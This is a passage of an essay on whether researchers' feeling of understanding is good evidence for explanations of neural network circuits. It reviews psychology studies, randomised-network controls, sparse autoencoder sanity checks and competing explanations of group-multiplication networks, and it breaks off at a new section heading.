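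Researchers later cited Glenberg and Epstein's result more than 100 times as proof that experts judge their understanding worse than novices. *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) reports no known replication and identifies several faults in the original study. Glenberg and Epstein had shown that physics courses affected gamma differently for physics and music texts, but not that they reliably lowered gamma for physics texts, which is the claim people cite. Music courses showed no such pattern. The study also tested understanding of each text with a single true-or-false question, which is a crude measure. The average participant had taken fewer than three physics courses, so "expert" overstates their training.

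Jee and colleagues ran a similar study using baseball. They had 98 undergraduates read five texts about baseball and five on general subjects, predict how many of five questions they would answer correctly on each text, and then take the test. A 45-item quiz measured how much each student knew about baseball.

| Relation with baseball knowledge | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Test scores on the baseball texts | 0.61 |
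| Predicted scores on the baseball texts | 0.54 |
| Telling better-understood baseball texts from worse ones | −0.08 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Closeness of predicted to actual scores | 0.25 |

Knowledge of baseball barely affected whether students could tell which texts they had understood best. Squaring the correlation shows that it explained about 0.6 percent of the variation (Jee and colleagues report "less than 0.1%", which doesn't match the correlation they give). Knowledgeable students' predictions were closer to their actual scores, as one would expect if they knew they were good at baseball questions. Students were not overconfident on average, predicting 2.5 right answers per baseball text and getting 3.1.

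So the claim that expertise makes people worse judges of their own understanding has little support. But neither experiment supported the idea that knowing a field helps people tell which particular explanations in it they have understood. Researchers need to make that judgement about specific explanations, because even if they correctly believe they are good at reading circuit papers in general, that doesn't help them decide which of two circuit explanations they have misunderstood.

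Evidence on professionals is more limited. Glenberg and Epstein cite Stuart Oskamp's finding (1965) that trained clinical psychologists were greatly overconfident in their predictions from case studies. They also cite a 1981 experiment in which undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 subjects and then took a test. The students did better in the subjects they ranked higher, but they were also more confident in their wrong answers in those subjects.

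Confidence was much more accurate when people rated it after answering a question. When Glenberg and Epstein's students rated how sure they were of an inference they had just judged, gamma rose to 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the surer answer was the right one roughly 70 percent of the time. *How causal information affects decisions* describes a similar pattern in people who rated their confidence after answering questions about managing diabetes and weight. On the diabetes question, the odds of a correct answer were nearly six times higher for people who were very confident than for people who were only somewhat confident, whether or not they had seen a causal diagram. The difference on the weight question was smaller and may have been due to chance.

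However, when Glenberg and Epstein asked the students to predict how they would do on a second question about the same text, gamma fell back to 0.06 and 0.02. The students could judge an answer they had just given, but not how well they had understood the text.

### Ylikoski's case for the illusion in science

Rozenblit and Keil limited their claims to ordinary people. Ylikoski extends them to scientists and gives several reasons, but admits that these reasons are hypotheses for which he found little direct evidence.

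Scientists have the same minds as everyone else, and the things that set science apart, such as instruments and standards of evidence, mostly aren't for judging explanations. Journals give authors detailed rules for presenting methods and data but none for presenting explanations, which tend to appear in vague form in the discussion section. Science courses don't teach students how to judge explanations either. Rozenblit and Keil's participants eventually read an expert's answer, but a scientist at the edge of a field has no such answer to compare with. Since nobody knows what the finished explanation will look like, it is even harder to notice that one's own is unfinished than it is with a sewing machine.

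Scientists also depend on colleagues in other fields, whose understanding they can't experience directly and usually can't test. They go by reputation, and colleagues have reasons to sound as though they understand more than they do. *You Understand, So I Understand*, a study of how people judge expert testimony, shows that people can feel they understand something better because others understand it. Participants rated their own understanding of a piece of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they read that scientists did not. They knew no more about the science in the first case. Keil (2010) suggests in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may overrate their understanding much as laypeople do, and that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what others understand.

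Ylikoski's last reason is that scientists mostly judge whether a theory is worth working on, not whether to accept it. They are then judging the promise of a future explanation, which nobody can examine yet.

Ylikoski lists specific ways the feeling of understanding could go wrong. One is that people confuse how well a hypothesis explains something with how much evidence there is for it. Psychologists have found that people think an event much more probable once they have a story that explains it, and that merely treating a hypothesis as true in order to explain something makes them more confident in it. Ylikoski adds that someone who is sure a hypothesis is true may also conclude that it gives them understanding. The psychologists' findings bear more directly on Trout's claim than the drop in ratings does, because here an explanation changes what people believe about the world without any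 new evidence.

Ylikoski also thinks scientists mistake description for explanation. A team that has worked hard to establish many facts about how an event happened will want to feel that it understands the event, even if those facts don't answer any question that anyone asked. Vague talk of "explanatory power" adds to the confusion, because an explanation can be powerful in several ways. It can be easy to use, accurate, or precise about what it explains, or it can still hold when background conditions change. These qualities can conflict, and a scientist who doesn't separate them may mistake ease of use for accuracy.

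Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well make this worse. Their best example is Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer but gave a wrong explanation for it, which would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Newton had good reason to feel that he understood, since his answer was correct. Rechecking that answer would not have exposed the mistake; he would have had to apply his explanation to a different question.

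*The Flatland Fallacy* makes the related argument that psychologists let the feeling of understanding draw them towards explanations that are too simple.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that scientists in general suffer from such illusions. He points out that all explanations are incomplete, and that a scientist who treats every explanation as provisional knows this. He is right that an incomplete explanation is an illusion only if someone takes it to be complete. Shiffrin and colleagues' example of aircraft wings has the same difficulty, because the engineers who model them admit that they can't fully explain why the models work, and it is unclear whether any of them believe otherwise. The general claim about scientists is therefore plausible, but no experiment described here has tested a representative group of them with Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Heck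 recommends formal modelling and preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions before collecting data. Preregistration would have exposed Newton's error only if he had registered a prediction about a different roll of the dice.

### Sudden insight

The feeling that an explanation has clicked often comes suddenly, and psychologists have studied that moment separately. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave people four kinds of puzzle. In one, people saw three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and looked for a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). After each solution, they said whether it had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. On the word puzzles, about 94 percent of the sudden solutions were correct, compared with 78 percent of the step-by-step ones. On puzzles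 with hard-to-recognise pictures, the figures were 78 and 68 percent.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Trout's claim, because here a feeling did go with being right. Part of the gap may come from guessing. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people who work step by step have a half-finished answer to offer when time runs short, whereas insight gives people either a complete answer or none. The puzzles are also an unusually favorable test of the feeling, because each has one short answer, and anyone who thinks of "apple" can check it against all three words in a second.

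In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed that a feeling of insight can make an unrelated claim seem truer. They asked 300 people to rate the truth of statements, some of which contained a word they had to unscramble first. Solving the anagram gave them no evidence about whether the statement was true, but they rated statements as truer when they had just solved one, even if the statements were false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment.

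The two results are compatible. The "aha" was fairly good evidence that people had solved the puzzle in front of them, but some of their confidence carried over to a claim that happened to appear with it. The same mistake is easy to make with explanations of complicated systems. A reader who suddenly sees what a difficult diagram means still has to find out whether it is right, and the pleasure of working out the meaning could easily make them more confident that it is.

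### People shown explanations of AI systems

Several experiments have compared how people feel about explanations of AI systems with what the explanations let them do. Most tested explanations of single decisions, which usually show how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion of explanatory depth in 40 people in a supervised study and 107 online workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like display and had to work out how the model behaved overall. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it, much as it had for zippers. Each explanation may have been clear enough, and participants seem to have mistaken that clarity for an understanding of the whole model.

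Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) measured prediction more directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They collected more than 2,000 responses from students with some training in computer science or statistics. In one kind of test, the students studied a model's decisions with explanations and then predicted its decisions on new inputs. In another, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted what the model would do if someone changed the input. The second is nearly a direct test of understanding in Ylikoski's sense.

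Very few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, improved predictions about data in tables, and a method based on typical examples helped with changed inputs. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them. This result is the most relevant of the group because it compares how the same people felt about explanations with their measured ability.

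Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They ran two online experiments and one in-person study, with tasks about the fat content of meals. Some participants predicted what the AI would say, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. How much people trusted and liked a system did not indicate how well they made decisions with it, and neither did success at predicting its output. An explanation that helps people foresee a model's output may not help them notice when the output is wrong.

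People can also trust an explanation that conveys no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, another got empty ones, and a third got none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it measured trust rather than understanding or prediction.

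A larger and more recent line of work concerns language models that explain their own answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that users who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and language models can easily produce long explanations. The users were judging answers, however, rather than the models' workings.

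Most of the people in these experiments were students, online workers or members of the public, and none of the studies was designed to test interpretability researchers, so they offer limited evidence about circuit explanations. Researchers spend weeks on a single network and can intervene on it to test their guesses, which Chromik's participants could not do with a spreadsheet. This could make researchers' feeling of understanding much better informed. But they also build the explanations they judge, and their careers depend on them, which could make that feeling less reliable. Jee and colleagues' results with baseball fans suggest that knowledge of a field alone would not ensure that researchers judge their understanding well. An experiment could test this by giving interpretability researchers a mixture of sound and unsound circuit explanations, asking them to rate how well they understand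 each network, and then asking them to predict what it does on inputs they haven't seen.

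## Does Trout's argument hold for circuit research?

Trout did not write about neural networks, so we need other evidence to tell whether his argument applies to circuits. At least one paper on circuits, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), cites a later article of his when suggesting that people expect a behaviour to have a single explanation partly for psychological reasons. But its experiments are on networks and do not measure anyone's sense of understanding.

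### The four steps applied to circuits

Trout's first step, that people accept explanations largely because they feel right, is only partly true of circuit research. Wang and colleagues measured how closely their 26 heads reproduced GPT-2 small's answers, so nobody has to take that list of heads on trust. But this faithfulness score doesn't test their account of what each head does, since it would have been the same if they had described the heads' roles differently. They tested many of the roles in separate experiments and admitted to skipping some checks. The main reason to believe in an unchecked role is that it fits the rest of the explanation, which is the sort of judgement that worried Trout.

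Trout's second step, that people stop looking once they are satisfied, is harder to assess, because researchers stop for many reasons. Wang and colleagues mention lack of time. Stopping early is also reasonable if a behaviour has only one correct explanation, since a researcher who finds one that fits has no reason to look for another. Méloux and colleagues think the field tacitly assumes that there is only one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find a similar assumption in researchers' talk of a network's "ground truth" features, or of "carving neural networks at their joints". A careful researcher who assumes this could therefore stop at the first satisfying explanation and go wrong only because others fit equally well.

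The third step depends on people explaining outcomes they already know, and circuit researchers nearly always do. Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-2 small picked the right name before they looked for the heads responsible. Méloux and colleagues distinguish between researchers who find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its components, and those who start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and search the network's activations for states that match the algorithm's steps. The second approach leaves less room for hindsight, since the researcher commits to an algorithm before looking inside the network. But researchers have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try, so they propose a few by hand, presumably ones they find easy to understand.

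Knowing the outcome does little harm if the explanation is then tested on something nobody used in composing it, as Wang and colleagues' circuit was on the sentences with two Marys. Readers are worse placed than researchers because they usually learn about a behaviour and its explanation at the same time. *Sensible AI* (2022) connects hindsight bias with interpretability tools in a similar situation, where software shows a radiologist a model's prediction along with a map of the image regions behind it. It argues that people make less sense of a prediction if they get the explanation before they have had time to think.

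According to the fourth step, the feeling is a valid cue only when the explanation rests on an accurate theory. Circuit researchers have a perfect theory of a network at one level, which Ptolemy lacked, because they know every weight and operation. But circuit narratives describe features, roles and signals, and the theory at this higher level is unsettled. Williams and colleagues note that the field is often called "pre-paradigmatic", that researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently, and that they have no agreed way of dividing a network into parts. Trout's exception for well-established theories therefore doesn't yet cover circuit narratives.

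### How much the feeling should change someone's mind

Even if all four steps hold, the feeling could still be useful evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

posterior odds = prior odds × *P*(feeling | true) / *P*(feeling | false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives a circuit narrative a 30 percent chance of being true, and that 90 percent of true narratives produce the feeling of understanding. If this narrative produces that feeling, the researcher's new estimate should depend on what percentage of false narratives also produce it.

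| False narratives that feel right | Chance of truth if this one feels right | Chance of truth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

If 60 percent of false narratives feel right, the feeling is weak evidence that a narrative is true, but its absence is quite strong evidence that the narrative is false. Even if every true narrative felt right, a narrative that felt right would still have only a 0.42 probability of being true, up from 0.39. For the feeling to make a researcher 95 percent sure that a narrative is true, only about one in 50 false narratives could feel right.

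The assumption that 90 percent of true narratives feel right may also be too generous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. A correct explanation of a network may need many more. Zhang and colleagues' enlarged version of the indirect object circuit, for example, is more accurate than the original and much harder to grasp. If true narratives are usually that hard to grasp, and only 40 percent of them feel right compared with 60 percent of false ones, the feeling should lower the researcher's confidence from 0.3 to 0.22.

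The feeling that a narrative is right becomes weaker evidence still when a researcher has tried many narratives. In the more favourable case, where only one false narrative in ten feels right, a researcher who tries 20 false ones has a 0.88 chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that feels right.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that one of the 20 narratives is true, and the researcher keeps the first one that feels right. The chance that they have kept the true one is only about 0.13. That is much higher than the 0.015 chance each narrative started with, but the starting chance was too low for the feeling to make a narrative probable. This calculation treats the narratives as independent, and real researchers do better by letting each experiment guide the next guess. But they also discard many ideas within seconds without counting them as tries, and readers of the finished paper can't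 count them either.

### What happens when the network has learned nothing

Researchers can get some idea of how often false stories look convincing by applying their usual methods to a network in which there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a similar experiment in neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations, and analysed the scans using a standard method of the time. The analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain as predictive of those situations. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by luck. In the same way, a researcher who considers 20 false stories will often find one that feels right.

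A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example with the language model BERT. Even with random weights, many of BERT's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, could also predict this with some accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. Cases are harder when a result is far better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

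The paper separates four ways for an explanation to fail. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it might affect a circuit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the data sample, the random seed or luck among many tests | A head looks important on one set of sentences and unimportant on another |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | No story with a few heads in fixed roles matches what the network does |
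| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different sets of roles account for the same results |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | A probe can read a name from the activations, so researchers say the network uses it |

A story can feel right in all four cases. Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and randomised controls catch many mismatches between measurement and claim. To run such a control as a formal test, researchers apply their method to *B* random networks as well as the trained one. If *k* of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the *p*-value is

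*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be enough.

*The Dead Salmons* tries this on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. A probe explained about 45 percent of the variation using only the embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. With random layers, this fell to about 38 percent by the end of the network. Probes on the trained layers did better,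 and in the last few layers the difference was much too large to be due to chance.

The control supported the claim that Pythia's later layers add something to its representation of places, but it also showed that most of what the probe read was already there before those layers. Someone who saw only the probe's score on the last layer could easily have concluded that the later layers had added all of it.

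### Convincing features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders give a closer comparison with the stories in circuit research, because researchers use them to find features and then describe those features in words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations. It writes each activation vector **x** as a weighted sum of directions **d**:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

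There are many more directions than numbers in **x**, but almost all the weights *z* are zero on any given input. Researchers hope each direction is a feature the network uses. To label a direction, they collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can score the label by marking words in other examples and asking a language model to judge, from the label alone, which markings are correct.

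Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for random versions of them. In one version they randomised all the weights, in another they kept the trained embeddings, and in a third they used the model from before training. They also ran the trained model but replaced each word with a new random vector every time it appeared, so no direction could track a word. They scored 100 directions from each autoencoder.

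In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially in larger models. Scores were close to chance in the version with a new vector for every word.

The label for one direction in a random network shows how easily a plausible story can arise. According to the label, the direction responds to nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". The texts that activated it most strongly mention Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and in each it activated on "Stark". A reader who saw only the label might think the network had a concept of ownership or power.

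However, many of the labels that scored well were probably true. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector, so a direction can respond to the word "papers" even though the network has learned nothing about papers. The label is accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the direction is part of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some still had accurate labels. In random networks, they mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained networks, and they mention an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

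These scores come from a language model, so they do not measure how many people would find the labels satisfying. But if people judged the labels similarly, a convincing label would be almost as common in a random network as in a trained one, and finding one would be very weak evidence that the network had learned the feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. One version had random directions that training could not change. On a scale where 1 is best, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well language models could interpret their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal editing, which tests whether changing a feature changes the model's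 output in a targeted way, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The causal editing result matters more for circuit research because it means a method can pass even a test based on intervention without having learned the right features.

The autoencoders were only partly random, and the parts that could learn may have made up for those that couldn't. That doubt doesn't apply to another experiment, in which Korznikov and colleagues tested fully trained autoencoders on artificial data. They had built the data from 3,200 directions, so they knew what the autoencoders should recover. When some directions were much more common than others, as features in real networks are, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Yet all four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, which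 researchers would normally take as a good sign.

### Many explanations of the same network

Randomised controls show that methods can find explanations where there is little or nothing to explain. Another problem is that many explanations may fit a network that has learned its task. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for each of the two cases where one input is 1 and the other is 0, and give 1 if either case holds. Both explanations are easy to follow and give the right output for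 every input. A person who heard either of them would probably feel that they understood how the network computes XOR.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical operation consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

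They also started from the algorithm, taking two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be running. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm to the value it would have had on a different input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. This test, called interchange intervention, is more demanding than running a circuit alone, but they still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

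As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve this problem, because several could be equally simple.

These networks are much simpler than a language model, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and rival explanations are especially easy to find for XOR. It has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model does far more than that, which might reduce the number of rivals, but it also has far more components, which might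 increase it. The problem persisted in a more realistic task. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The experiment did not test whether people would find the 45,543 interpretations satisfying, and many may be too awkward for anyone to propose. It therefore doesn't show how often false explanations feel right. But it does undermine the reasoning that would justify stopping at the first explanation that fits, because a reader who saw only one of these interpretations, with its perfect score, would have no hint that the others existed.

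Evidence on larger networks is less direct. *The Dead Salmons* reports a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods of causal abstraction, which match the steps of an algorithm to states of a network, can produce explanations even for random networks. One danger is that researchers allow too flexible a translation between the algorithm and the network. The translation itself can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, and a researcher might get an excellent score for an algorithm that the network does not run.

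Williams and colleagues would warn against treating every set of rival explanations as a failure. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and all of these explanations can be right. Different ways of dividing up a network might likewise suit different purposes, such as controlling its output or predicting how it will handle new inputs. In that case, a satisfying explanation may be true even if a very different one is too.

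This is a good reason not to expect a single correct description of a network, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. If a neuron detects whether both inputs are on in one explanation, and whether at least one is on in another, the explanations contradict each other about what that neuron computes, and they couldn't both be right even if they served different purposes.

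### How far easy experiments answer Trout

Circuit researchers have a strong reply to Trout because they can get better feedback than almost any other scientists. A researcher with access to a network can copy it exactly, run it on any input, and change any number inside it, whereas nobody can rerun an extinction. Despite its warnings, *The Dead Salmons* counts full access, freedom to intervene, and the ability to build random controls as advantages over other sciences. If overconfidence persists partly because people lack feedback, as Trout thought, researchers who can check a guess the same afternoon should be much less prone to it.

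An example from the same paper shows how an intervention can decide between explanations that a faithfulness score can't separate. A system copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. There are three candidate explanations: *A* carries the signal, *B* does, or both do. Either node gives the right output every time when the other is set to 0. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between *A* and *B*, because they are the same size.

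If we now set *X* to 0 and force *A* to be 1, the real system outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only *B* predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing *B* to be 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only *A* in the same way, leaving the one with both nodes. We can therefore single out one explanation with two interventions, which we could not do by reflecting on how the three felt.

The example works because someone already knew where to intervene. In a large network, a second route may matter only in certain contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations, and some interventions can mislead. The XOR experiments also showed that a good score for one explanation doesn't rule out an equally good score for another. Researchers have to think of a rival explanation before they can test it, and they are less likely to think of one once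 they are satisfied with the explanation they have.

Access to a network also doesn't ensure that anyone runs the right test. Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022. Zhang and colleagues didn't find until 2026 that the circuit reproduces few of the model's wrong answers, although the model was available the whole time. The experiment required only that someone think of counting right and wrong answers separately.

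The reply to Trout is more convincing for some judgements than for others. A researcher who predicts the effect of ablating a particular head can check the prediction almost at once. After several hundred such predictions, their hunches about single heads might become quite accurate, much as the people whom Arkes and colleagues trained with persistent feedback stopped being overconfident. A narrative about a whole circuit can't be checked so quickly, because it makes claims about many components and about inputs that nobody has tried, and there is no answer key like the one Korznikov and colleagues had for their artificial data. A researcher could therefore have excellent intuitions about ablations and still judge circuit narratives poorly.

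Hindsight can make even the quick feedback less useful. A researcher who ablates a head, sees the result and thinks "of course" may be misremembering what they expected, like the people in the Nixon study, and will learn little about how good their intuitions are. They could run thousands of experiments this way and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Writing down the prediction before each experiment takes a minute and prevents this misremembering.

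## Tidy explanations that were later revised, and some that held

A circuit explanation can be tidy because it has only a few parts, because those parts fit with one another and with what readers already know, or because it tells a story with no gap between the input and the answer. These qualities make an explanation easier to follow and probably more satisfying. Some of them may also be signs that it is true.

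### Tidiness as a virtue and as a trap

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. They distinguish virtues from "explanatory values", the properties that scientists happen to prize. Their list of virtues includes simplicity, consistency and unification, which is the ability to connect many separate observations.

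There is a good argument for including simplicity. An explanation with many adjustable parts can fit almost any result, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a related idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. They give an explanation *E* the score

hv(*E*) = log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. *E* is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Adding an exception to rescue a failed prediction improves the fit but also adds complexity, so it helps only if the improvement is worth the cost. They also separate accuracy on the data people had when they composed the explanation from "fruitfulness", which is accuracy on data that came later.

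Simplicity is hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three measures: the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently, and even the number of entities depends on what one counts as an entity. Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit has seven parts if one counts groups of heads and 26 if one counts individual heads.

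*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) treats the feeling that tidy explanations produce as a signal to stop looking, as Ylikoski does, and calls it a "thought-terminating heuristic". Anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can make people stop before they notice the flaws. In a later paper, Nguyen accepts that people must rely on shortcuts, because the world is too vast for anyone to understand alone. Nguyen worries mainly about manipulators, but a researcher who cuts awkward details to make a paper readable could unintentionally have the same effect.

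Both views can be right. A short description might be a sign of truth even if a feeling of ease is not, since the feeling also depends on what a reader already knows. Other researchers have closely examined several circuit explanations after they were proposed. Such work can show that an explanation is false because the network does not perform the computation described, that it is incomplete, or that people have wrongly generalised it to networks or inputs it does not fit.

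### Three explanations of how networks combine permutations

Three books on a shelf can be arranged in six ways, so there are six ways to rearrange them, counting the one that leaves them alone. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. The order can matter, because swapping the first two books and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

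Five books have 120 rearrangements, or permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two permutations, *a* and *b*, and name the single permutation *ab* that has the same effect as doing both. They explained the result using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each member of a group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the network, on their account, does the following:

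1. It looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies ρ(*ab*) by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when *c* = *ab*.

This explanation is very tidy, because it applies to every finite group and includes an earlier explanation of modular addition as a special case. It also had a lot of supporting evidence. Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the main network's logits. Removing the signal for the larger of the two ρ(*ab*) matrices raised the network's loss, its measure of error, from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks, trained on seven groups, used this algorithm.

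The weakest evidence was for the multiplication in step 2. In the main cluster of neurons, ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variation. Most of the rest reflected ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) separately.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a certain property, such as all those that put book A in last place. In their account, a typical neuron adds one number for the first permutation to another for the second. The numbers cancel when the combined permutation puts a certain book in a certain place. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules that placement out. Many such neurons together rule out every answer but one.

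They trained 128 networks on permutations of five items. When they removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two. The explanation also implies that flipping the sign of one of a neuron's two numbers should ruin the cancellation, while flipping both should do no harm. When they tested this, accuracy was 0 percent after flipping one and 100 percent after flipping both. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is odd or even. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted cosets equally well.

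In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors. This explains why the neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, although they had expected the two to be equally simple. On Wu and colleagues' account, this is because the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

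Wu and colleagues then tested how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others. It also calculates how much the real network could differ from the idealised one. Wherever the margin is greater than this possible difference, the real network must give the right answer.

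| Basis of the guarantee | Networks | Mean accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | all 100 | 100% |
| Coset explanation | all 100 | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | all 100 | 50.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | the 55 in which they found no departure from it | 91.7% |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was near 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. By trying and failing to prove a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks at zero depart from the explanation, so they claim to understand only about half of all the networks. They report no separate figure for Chughtai and colleagues' explanation, but say that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

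The coset explanation is best described as incomplete rather than false. Its guarantee is zero because the program assumes the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open, and this one leaves a lot open, including which numbers the neurons assign when they do not cancel. Wu and colleagues describe both earlier explanations as correct about individual neurons but imprecise about how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues' claim that the network multiplies matrices did worse, since Stander and colleagues looked for the multiplication and did not find it.

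The most worrying result came when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have counted strongly against it.

### Clocks, pizzas and modular addition

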